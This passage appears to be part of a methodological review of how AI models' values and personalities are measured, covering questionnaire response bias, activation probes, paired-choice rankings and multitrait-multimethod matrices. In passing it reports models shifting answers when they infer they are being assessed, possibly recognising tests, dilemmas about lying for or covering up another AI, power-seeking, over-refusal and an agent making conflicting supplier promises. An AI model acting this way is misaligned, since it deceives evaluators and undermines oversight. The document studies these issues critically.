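A respondent with F = 4.5 and R = 1.5 has a trait score of 4.5 and no bias. A respondent who answers 4 to every item has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. A questionnaire with only normally worded items would score the second respondent at 4, as cautious, while one with only reversed items would score them at 2, as careless.

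These formulas do not detect social desirability bias. If carefulness seems the better quality, a model that gives socially desirable answers will agree with the first item and disagree with the second, just as a cautious model would. One way to detect this bias is to vary how obvious the test is. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites evidence that models shift towards desirable answers when they can infer that someone is assessing them.

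### Fifty-six models and one bias

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this logic to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-item personality inventory. The averages F and R will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

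Under Meyer and colleagues' model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the stable differences between respondents when the correlation is ρ. For neuroticism, this share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people. Across all five traits, it is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

Bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, including tasks in which the model chose between gambles. Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability coefficient based on how well the items agree, reached 0.85 to 0.96 for the models on instruments with few or no reversed items. Most psychologists would be satisfied with those figures, but agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced instruments. The pattern held when the researchers flipped the answer order, read the model's answer probabilities instead of its text, or let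 the model see its earlier answers.

Some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so the habit is not simply acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy explains it and leave the cause open. They conclude that the profiles are "not properties of the models themselves", although the bias is fairly stable within each model, at least on similar instruments. It could therefore be possible to identify a model from its profile even if the profile misdescribes its values, which would reconcile this result with the evidence for stability.

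The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, not of their scores. If training made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to those differences, even if it strongly affected each model's behaviour. The sample also contains 46 open models, some very small. Bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open ones, but still well above the average person's.

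The result may also carry over only partly to value questionnaires. Researchers usually score Schwartz's values by subtracting each respondent's average answer, so a model that adds one point to every answer gets the same profile as one that does not. Personality scores are usually not corrected this way. But subtraction fails if the bias varies between items, or if the researcher wants to know how much a model values something in absolute terms.

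### Five traits or one

Even without response bias, a questionnaire designed for people may not sort a model's answers into meaningful categories. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tested this by sampling hundreds of answers from each of three GPT models. The personality dimensions that appeared fairly clearly in 365 people's answers did not appear in the answers of two of the models. The third model could not be analysed because it gave the same answer to some items every time.

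Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, repeated this across models instead of across samples from one model. They evaluated five Big Five personality inventories and found that the original items did not describe language models adequately, though adapted versions could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they were hardly distinguishable.

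The 3% is not disqualifying on its own, because the choice of model also explained about 3% of the variation on Anthropic's axis from deference to caution, and that was enough to rank models over many conversations. The near-perfect correlations are a bigger problem because they leave almost no discriminant validity. An inventory that reports five scores but measures about two things makes a model's profile look much more detailed than the evidence supports.

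Social desirability could explain the merging, since most of the five traits have an end that sounds better. In support of this, Zierahn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored closer to the desirable end than the same models without that training. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result, because training could push most models in the same desirable direction while response bias accounts for the remaining differences between them.

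### Test scores compared with behaviour

Jung and colleagues paired each of their tests with a task that someone might really give to a model:

| Test | Task | What counted as evidence of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for male and female candidates | Gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race | Better-off areas for white users than for Black users |
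| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Advice that affirms a value such as care or respect for authority |

Scores on the different tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism. But most scores correlated only weakly and positively with behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in a more biased way.

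This illustrates why agreement between similar methods is weak evidence. Both tests ask directly for opinions on sensitive subjects, and a model trained to reject prejudiced statements will reject them in both. Jung and colleagues suggest that this training may not take effect in a subtler task, such as writing a letter.

The negative correlations are less certain than the absence of strong positive ones. Jung and colleagues left one model out of this comparison because it did not follow the task instructions well enough. With 16 models, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to just below zero, and models from the same family are not independent observations. Model size may also contribute to the negative correlations. Within families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test and to give more biased housing recommendations, and they may have learned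 more about both which answers are expected on the test and which neighbourhoods are wealthy. Even so, the test would not help a company choose a model for a housing website, and might lead it to choose badly.

Choi and colleagues instead changed the questionnaire. They compared standard questionnaires with Value Portrait, whose items come from 104 real requests for advice. Each item shows a request and a possible response, and the model rates how similar the response is to its own thoughts. For example, someone asks what to do about a wedding if the groom's terminally ill father dies close to the date, and the response advises cancelling it for now. Psychologists call a test's resemblance to the real setting ecological validity.

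The models' scores on the 40-item values questionnaire differed from their Value Portrait scores by an average of 0.74 points on a six-point scale. Part of this gap may come from models rating everything higher on one instrument than on the other, because Choi and colleagues apparently compared raw ratings without subtracting each model's average. That problem doesn't affect the order in which each model ranks the values, and the correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.91 for GPT-4o to −0.08 for GPT-4.1 nano.

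The models also answered more consistently on the standard questionnaires, where the average correlation between items for the same value was 0.44 to 0.49, compared with 0.22 on Value Portrait. When Choi and colleagues asked the models which value each item measured, the models were right for 89% and 95% of the items on two standard questionnaires but only 20% of those in Value Portrait. The researchers suspect that models recognise what the standard items measure and give the expected answers.

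That explanation fits, but Value Portrait is also imperfect. It linked an item to a value when 46 people's ratings of the item correlated above 0.3 with their scores for that value. With 520 items and ten values, there are 5,200 possible links, and up to about 110 would pass that threshold by chance unless Value Portrait corrected for the number of tests. Wrong links would lower both the agreement between items and the models' success in naming the value. Value Portrait also still relies on the model's description of itself, so its results may not match what the model would advise about the wedding.

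### Self-ratings compared with internal activations

If a questionnaire answer reports something inside the model, it should match a measurement taken there. Martorell and Bianchi tested this with probes, simple classifiers that detect signals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes. To build a probe for happiness, they had a model answer neutral questions once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, and the probe's score is how far a new text's activations lie along it.

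A real model has thousands of activations for each word, but two are enough to show the idea. If happy answers average (3, 1) and sad ones (1, 1), only the first number distinguishes them. An answer at (2.6, 4) would score 2.6, above the midpoint of 2, so it falls on the happy side.

Martorell and Bianchi studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers opened a side branch of the conversation and asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was on a scale from 0 to 9. They took readings from a probe both over the model's response before the question and at the start of its answer to the question.

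Over the ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell. Even where a rating was significantly and positively linked to the probe score taken before the question, that score explained an average of only 2.0% of the rating's variance. Probe scores taken after the question explained an average of 13.6%, but some of that increase may be artificial because they come from the same computation that produces the rating.

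Asking the question also shifted the probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much, so any rating question may have this effect. The ratings were also not very specific, since a rating was linked more closely to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

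The ratings still moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations when the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, a technique called steering. The models seem to use some of this internal information in their ratings, but the ratings are a poor guide to the state the models were in before the question. Larger models did no better, although the largest tested had 27 billion parameters, well short of the largest models in use.

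Martorell and Bianchi studied moods, not values, and used only one wording for each rating question. But the same problem could easily affect value questionnaires. Asking a model how much it cares about honesty may put it in quite a different state than asking it to review a café owner's business plan.

### What a probe can establish about values

A probe for caution could track a model's caution throughout a conversation without interrupting it, and would not depend on how the model describes itself. If the probe could separate cautious from incautious answers it was not trained on, the activations must contain information that distinguishes them. Steering the model along the probe's direction can then show whether that direction affects what the model writes. When Martorell and Bianchi steered responses both ways along their probes, a separate language model picked the response that better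 expressed the intended state 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state.

The direction might still represent something other than caution. Like a labeller, a probe might track length, and steering along the direction might then produce longer answers that happen to contain more warnings. Testing the probe on padded answers without warnings would be a useful check too.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model itself holds the value. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which emotion probes responded to the emotions of any character in the text, and they accept that their own probes may measure something closer to expressed feeling than to an independent internal state. A caution probe might likewise react to a nervous user, or to a careful character in a story the model is writing.

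A probe reading also describes only one moment, so it can't show by itself that a model has a disposition, which has to hold across settings. A probe trained on chat would have to distinguish careful from careless payments before it could support the claim that a model will be cautious when paying a firm's invoices. Steering the model along the probe's direction would also have to change how often it asks for confirmation before paying.

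## Testing values with set choices and observed actions

A model can agree with every flattering item on a questionnaire, because agreeing with one doesn't rule out agreeing with another. Researchers can instead write scenarios in which no answer fully serves two values at once, and record which value the model puts first. Suppose a waitress tells a café's scheduling assistant in confidence that she is looking for another job, and the owner then asks the assistant whether the waitress will be there in the summer. The assistant can't answer fully without betraying the waitress or evade the question without misleading the owner. A single choice reveals little because it could depend on a detail such as how close the summer is, so researchers write many scenarios for each pair of values and count how often the model puts each value first.

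### Turning choices into a ranking

In this invented example, a model faces 100 dilemmas for each pair of three values:

| Pair | Times the model chose the first value |
|---|---|
| Privacy or truthfulness | 67 |
| Truthfulness or care | 67 |
| Privacy or care | 80 |

The Bradley-Terry method, a standard way to rank things from paired comparisons, gives each value a strength s and assumes that:

probability of choosing value i over value j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

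Strengths of 4 for privacy, 2 for truthfulness and 1 for care fit these counts, since 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) are both 67% and 4/(4+1) is 80%. The Elo scale from chess converts the ratio of two strengths into a difference of 400 × log₁₀(s_i / s_j) points, which puts privacy 120 points above truthfulness and 241 above care.

The first two rows already imply the third, so the third serves as a check on them. If the model had chosen privacy over care only 60 times, the best-fitting strengths would predict about 59, 59 and 68 choices, when the model actually made 67, 67 and 60. Privacy would still rank first, but so poor a fit would rarely happen by chance, and a single ranking would misdescribe what the model does. If the model had usually chosen care over privacy, its choices would form a cycle and no ranking would fit them.

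The result also depends on the stakes in the scenarios. If the privacy dilemmas involve medical records and the competing claims of care involve hurt feelings, the model will probably favor privacy, and reversing the stakes could reverse the ranking. It helps to vary the stakes within one scenario, such as the number of colleagues who would lose their holidays if the waitress left without notice, and find where the model's choice changes.

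### Rankings as a warning of risky behaviour

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used dilemmas and Elo ratings to rank 16 values in more than 20 models. They call the procedure LitmusValues and the set of dilemmas AIRiskDilemmas. The values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each of 1,040 yes-or-no questions about risky behaviour into ten dilemmas, and the researchers used a random sample of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminal patients.

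The leading models all ranked privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, a writing tutor told to grade only technique finds a coded plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

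The rankings were fairly stable across settings such as healthcare and education, and letting a model reason for longer hardly changed them. They had little in common with the rankings two of the models gave when the researchers asked them directly which value mattered more.

Some of this stability could come from the format. The prompt always lists doing the act as "Action 1" and not doing it as "Action 2", and the model has to pick one. The original questions ask about acts such as lying to protect another AI, so "Action 1" is probably the risky option in most dilemmas. A model that tends to answer "Action 2" would then seem to prize truthfulness in every setting. Swapping the labels in half of the dilemmas would show how much this tendency affects the results.

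Most actions also have several values behind them. In a dilemma about whether to play down another AI's risks, protection is a reason for either option, so the choice is not evidence of how much the model values protection. Professionalism and truthfulness are both reasons to report the risks accurately, so choosing to do so raises the scores for both.

Chiu and colleagues hope such rankings can give early warning of risky behaviour. In their dilemmas, a model's chosen action was 2.89 times as likely to involve power-seeking when creativity supported it as when creativity did not. The ratio for truthfulness was 0.22. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks from descriptions of the same actions, so some of these links may be true almost by definition. For example, a labeller that has marked an action as truthful is unlikely to also mark it as deceptive.

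The better evidence comes from HarmBench, a separate test of whether models carry out harmful requests. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy tended to have safer HarmBench results (a rank correlation of 0.51), while those with higher ratings for care tended to have less safe ones (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated with HarmBench results at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about one. These six findings are not independent, because Elo ratings are relative and many of the models belong to the same families. Correlations of this size are also too weak to show whether any single model is safe.

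### What consistent choices prove

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between states of the world instead of named values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models say which of two they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They then fitted a model in which the appeal of each outcome varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ:

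probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If X's average is 1 higher than Y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose X with probability Φ(0.71), or 76%. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this approach allows some outcomes to vary more in appeal than others.

Larger models expressed firmer preferences and contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin flip. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

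The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers follow some ordering, but not that the ordering reflects values. A model that always chose the more pleasant-sounding outcome would also avoid cycles. Mazeika and colleagues describe their data as mainly stated preferences, so it remains unclear whether the same ordering guides what a model does when working on a task.

### When the format decides the answer

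The main objection to forced choices is that the answers change with details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, the wording and whether the model may decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured several of these effects in five leading models. On 180 opinion questions, they reversed the order of the answers or had the models reply with a number instead of the answer's text. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation of 15 countries' average answers.

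They found similar effects when the models made decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between two versions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions, as did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Unlike reversing the order of the options, some of these changes could reasonably affect the answer. An applicant and a manager might judge a letter differently, and an answer given after some reasoning may be better considered.

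A common way to correct for order effects is to ask each question in both orders and average the results, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This stops the order from favouring either option, but it can make the model's preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model has underlying odds of 70 to 30 in favour of outcome X, and coming first multiplies an option's odds by six. The model will choose X 93% of the time when X comes first and 28% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which correctly shows that the model prefers X but understates how strongly. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability gives the correct 70%.

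Averaging can also hide the problem. A model that always answers "A" averages 50% on every pair, just like a model that considers each pair and is indifferent. Researchers should report both the average and how often swapping the order changed which option the model chose.

Reordering the options does not make up for a missing neutral answer. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues revisited this result using a four-point scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries ranked equally.

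This is evidence against GPT-4o having a strong preference between nationalities, but it doesn't prove that it has none. "No preference" is also the answer a developer would want, so the model may have learned to give it whenever it is available. A forced choice can instead exaggerate a preference, because it records the direction but not the strength. A model that leans very slightly towards one answer will give that answer every time at temperature zero. The forced version is still informative about situations that require a choice, such as sending the only free ambulance to one of two callers. For most other purposes, a study should offer the neutral answer in at least half of the questions and report both sets of results.

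Khan and colleagues do not claim that such evaluations can never work. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, as social scientists often do, and look for changes in method that would overturn their own findings.

### Letting models answer freely

Researchers can also avoid the effects of answer options by not offering any. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that put two values in conflict and let twelve models reply in their own words. In one request, a user about to address their company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

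This study, a collaboration between Anthropic and outside researchers, started from 150,000 random pairs from Anthropic's list of 3,307 values. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 wrote a request for each pair, plus two versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which the researchers identified about 300,000 as sufficiently distinct. The models that answered were five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI.

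To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale for each request, describing what an answer would look like at each point from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then matched each model's answer to a point. Zhang and colleagues used this method because asking directly for a number gave unreliable scores. For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each of the two values and took the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. A request counted as high-disagreement at 1.5 or above. Six scores of 5 and six of 2 would give exactly 1.5, while eleven scores of 4 and one of 0 would give only 1.1, so the measure mostly picks out requests that divide the models into groups with different scores.

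At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. On a subset of the requests where they differed most, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI models on efficiency and Gemini 2.5 Pro on emotional depth. Models from the same developer were less alike on business effectiveness and social equity. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude models also declined potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, but usually explained why. o3 was the most likely to refuse outright.

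The researchers selected requests that the models disagreed about, so these differences exaggerate how different the models would seem in ordinary use. The list of values and the judge both come from Anthropic, so the doubts about a Claude labeller scoring Claude models apply here too.

Zhang and colleagues ran the study mainly to find faults in specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. If models trained on the same document disagree sharply, the document may be contradictory or vague. The researchers had three models judge whether five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five failed to comply on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Some of these cases involved real contradictions in the specification. Under the specification, for example, models should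 assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information, which some legitimate researchers request.

The contrast between low and high disagreement is large, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the judges. The 9.7% is based on a majority vote, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. The judges agreed only moderately (0.42 after correcting for chance). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disputes to different readings of the specification, which supports their point about vagueness but makes the compliance figures hard to interpret. Free answers therefore avoid the problem of option order but raise the problem of how to score them.

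### One dilemma as a survey item and as a request for advice

Pourdavood used both formats on the same subjects. He took the 55 World Values Survey items on which countries differ widely and rewrote each one as a personal problem. For example, the survey asks people to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10. In the advice version, a father from a traditional family says his 19-year-old son has just come out as gay, and asks what to do.

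On the survey items, Claude Sonnet 4's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages for Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85), while the United States ranked 14th (0.77). On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

Pourdavood correctly describes this as a position that no human population holds, but that makes it sound more extreme than it is. A national average can reach 10 only if everyone answers 10, and in a country that averages 9.02, many people presumably do. Comparing Claude with individual respondents would show whether its whole set of answers is unusual for a person. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scale may inflate the gap, and that Claude may simply favour extreme answers.

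A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 placed each piece of advice on the survey's scale. A human coder who rated 40 of the replies agreed closely with its ratings (kappa = 0.93). Pourdavood then added a sentence in which the user says they are writing from one of 12 countries. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. Claude's position changed in only 138 of 545 comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the named country's average.

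The advice format also showed how Claude made its case, which a rating from 1 to 10 would not. Claude presented several sides but leaned towards one in 61% of replies, gave a clear instruction in 30%, and deferred to the user's own culture or values in under 4%. On gender and family, 80% of replies were clear instructions, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion. The coder never gave a score above 9 on the ten-point scales, so the coding alone could explain a small gap between the survey and advice scores.

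When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15% to 44%. The remaining answers had a 0.98 correlation with the earlier ones, but they covered only 33 of the 55 items. The instruction therefore affects which values a survey can measure, even if it hardly affects the answers Claude still gives.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the differences between languages that Anthropic found in real conversations, because naming a country in an English message is a much smaller change than writing in Hindi, and people who write in different languages also differ in other ways. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied both country and language, putting ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage to three models for users from ten countries in seven languages. This design is better for separating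 the two influences, although its 840 scored responses amount to only 28 for each dilemma and model.

### From choices to conduct

In all of these tests, the model only describes or recommends an action. Chiu and colleagues call their results revealed preferences, but a model that answers "Action 2" has only chosen an action, such as reporting someone or stopping a trial, and has not taken it. In a task with tools, a model can make payments, edit files or write to customers inside a simulated business, and researchers can examine what it did. In Andon Labs' simulation, for example, Sonnet 4.6 promised exclusivity to several suppliers at once.

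To test whether a model is cautious with a firm's invoices, researchers could give it 100 of them, change the bank details on a few, and count how often it pays, asks for confirmation or contacts the supplier. An ordinary program can do the counting without a labeller. The task also tests whether the model notices the suspicious details, which a written dilemma would have to mention. This makes the result more useful to the firm but harder to interpret as a value, because a model that pays the wrong account may be careless or may have missed the change. Asking the model afterwards whether the details had changed would help to distinguish these explanations.

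The work is mainly in building and running the simulation. A dilemma takes one short reply, but a task may take hundreds of steps, so researchers usually have far fewer results from tasks. If one model asks for confirmation in 70% of tasks and another in 60%, a study needs about 350 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating one task 350 times would measure behaviour in that task precisely but would provide little evidence about behaviour in others.

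In both dilemmas and simulations, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use. More realistic tasks reduce this risk but cannot rule it out, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, at least when the model has a reason to look good.

### Controlled scenarios and real conversations

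Set scenarios give researchers much more control than conversation data does. Researchers can send identical requests to every model, so they do not have to adjust, as Anthropic did, for the different tasks and users that each model attracts. They can also change one detail at a time, such as the user's country, and attribute any change in the answers to that detail.

Scenarios also let researchers study situations that may be too rare even in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Researchers can write a thousand requests that involve any conflict they choose, including conflicts no user has raised yet.

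In real conversations, people write vaguely, change their minds and supply details over many messages, while most of these dilemmas spell out the whole conflict in one message. Scenarios also don't show how often a conflict arises. Suppose one model scores 2 points higher than another for caution on medical dilemmas and the same on everything else. If 5% of real requests are medical, the average difference across everyday use is only 0.1 points. A clinic choosing a model for its helpline would still need to know about the 2-point difference.

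## Testing whether the methods agree

Researchers who have scored the same AI models with several methods can check whether the models that rank high on one method also rank high on another. But a single correlation is hard to interpret. If caution scores from conversation labels and a questionnaire correlate at 0.60, both methods might be measuring caution, or both might give agreeable models high scores on every value. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate such explanations. It covers at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and shows the correlation between every pair of trait-method combinations.

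### Reading the matrix

In this invented example, researchers measure caution and honesty in 60 models. A labeller records how often each value appears in each model's conversations, and the models rate statements about themselves in a questionnaire. The models also complete simulated office tasks, where an ordinary program counts how often each model asks for confirmation before an irreversible step (caution) and how often it reports its own mistakes (honesty). The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the others are correlations across the 60 models.

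| | Labels: caution | Labels: honesty | Questionnaire: caution | Questionnaire: honesty | Actions: caution | Actions: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: caution | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Labels: honesty | 0.45 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Questionnaire: caution | 0.30 | 0.27 | (0.92) | | | |
| Questionnaire: honesty | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Actions: caution | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | (0.80) | |
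| Actions: honesty | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske's most basic criterion, convergent validity, is that two methods that measure the same value should correlate well above zero. With 60 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations between labels and actions are well above that threshold, at 0.55 for caution and 0.48 for honesty. Those between labels and the questionnaire are just above it (0.30 and 0.28), and those between the questionnaire and actions are below it (0.15 and 0.12).

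The other criteria test discriminant validity. Two measures of the same value should correlate more strongly than measures of different values made by different methods. For labels and actions, the same-value correlations (0.55 and 0.48) are well above the different-value ones (0.20 and 0.18). For labels and the questionnaire, they are almost the same (0.30 and 0.28 against 0.29 and 0.27), so a model's labelled caution predicts its questionnaire score for honesty about as well as its score for caution. The agreement that just passed the first check is therefore not specific to either value.

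Two measures of the same value should also correlate more strongly than two different values measured by the same method. Labelled caution passes because it correlates 0.55 with caution in actions and 0.45 with labelled honesty. Labelled honesty passes narrowly (0.48 against 0.45). The questionnaire fails badly, because its caution score correlates 0.75 with its own honesty score and at most 0.30 with any other measure of caution. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing this criterion was probably typical of research on differences between people.

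Finally, the values should relate to one another in the same way whichever method measures them. This check is weak with two values, because there is only one relationship to compare, but demanding with more. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists, Campbell and Fiske compared the correlations among 22 traits in the trainees' ratings of themselves with those in their teammates' ratings of them. Across the 231 pairs of traits, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.84, so trainees and teammates largely agreed about which traits go together.

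In the example, the labels and the actions seem to measure caution and honesty as two separate things. The questionnaire mostly measures something else, although it has the highest reliabilities in the table.

### When a high correlation comes from the method

The correlation of 0.75 between caution and honesty in the questionnaire most likely comes from a response habit, with some models choosing high numbers, or flattering answers, for every item. The correlation is 0.45 when both values are measured by labels and 0.20 when both are measured by actions. It is never above 0.29 when the two values are measured by different methods. A researcher who had only the questionnaire might conclude that cautious models tend to be honest.

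Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in a 1937 study of rats. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, presumably because an energetic rat runs a lot whether it is hungry or thirsty. That correlation is about as high as those between repeated measurements of hunger (0.83) and of thirst (0.92). But hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger in an obstruction box, where a rat has to get past an obstacle to reach food.

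The matrix is also useful when methods partly overlap. Suppose a language model scores both the conversation labels and the answers to dilemmas, and gives polite models inflated scores on every value. All the correlations between the two methods will rise, including those between different values. The researcher can then look at how much higher the same-value correlations are than the rest, because the bias affects this difference much less.

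An error shared by both methods does not show up in the matrix if it affects only one value. If the language model wrongly rates long answers as cautious in both methods, the two caution scores will correlate with each other and not with the scores for other values, just as they would if both methods were valid.

Campbell and Fiske also point out that nobody can show that a trait differs from all other traits, only from those in the matrix. A study of caution should therefore include the values most likely to be confused with it, such as politeness, and at least one expected to be unrelated to it.

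### What factor models add

Comparing cells by eye becomes difficult as the matrix grows, and every cell contains random error. Statisticians have therefore developed factor models, which treat each score as the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, and estimate all three together. With such a model, a researcher could in principle estimate that 40% of the variation in a questionnaire score comes from caution, 45% from the questionnaire format and 15% from random error.

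*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the version of the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea, in which traits can correlate with traits and methods with methods. The software frequently finds no stable solution, or returns an impossible one such as a negative variance, even on simulated data built to fit the model. Simpler versions usually run because they restrict the method effects, for example by assuming that methods are uncorrelated. That would be a bad assumption for two methods that rely on the same labeller. Marsh and colleagues report that experts disagree about which version to use.

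They propose returning to the original criteria, with two improvements. First, researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several items, so that they can remove random error from the correlations. Second, they test formally whether each criterion holds. Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 school students. Studies of AI will rarely have more than a few dozen models to compare, so for now they will usually have to rely on the simple matrix.

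Researchers have also begun to adapt the matrix to language models. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating changes to the prompt, such as paraphrase or translation, as the methods. The framework is still theoretical. Agreement between two paraphrases is also closer to reliability than to validity. Campbell and Fiske put the two on one scale, which runs from agreement between methods that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between methods that are as different as possible (validity).

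### How low reliability limits agreement

Two methods can measure exactly the same value and still correlate weakly if either of them is noisy. Charles Spearman worked out the relationship in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose labels have a reliability of 0.90 and human ratings, based on a few answers per model, have a reliability of 0.40. Even if both measured exactly the same value, they would correlate only 0.60 on average (the square root of 0.90 × 0.40), and a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.48.

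Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities corrects for their unreliability. In the invented matrix, the correlation of 0.55 between labels and actions for caution becomes 0.55 / √(0.90 × 0.80), or 0.65. Reporting both correlations helps readers distinguish methods that measure different things from methods that need more data.

The correction stretches the confidence interval along with the estimate, so it does not make a result more certain. It also assumes that the two methods' random errors are unrelated. It removes only random error, so a stable response habit counts as part of the "true" score. If two questionnaires agree because a model gives high answers to both, the correction will make that agreement look stronger.

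### Self-reports, human ratings and model judges across 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models' self-reports with observations by people and other models. The questionnaires in earlier studies had predicted models' behaviour poorly, but perhaps only because psychologists designed them for people.

To rule this out, Contreras wrote 300 items about ways language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. For 240 of them, the model rates a statement about itself from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each of the other 60 describes a situation and offers four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

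Contreras then used factor analysis to find groups of statements on which the models' answers rose and fell together. This produced five traits, measured by 100 of the 240 statements:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, giving structured answers and showing enthusiasm.
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** refusing ambiguous requests and signalling caution.
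- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha is at least 0.93 for every trait. The first 15 rounds of answers and the last 15 yield the same five traits, and the models' scores in the two halves correlate at 0.965 or more.

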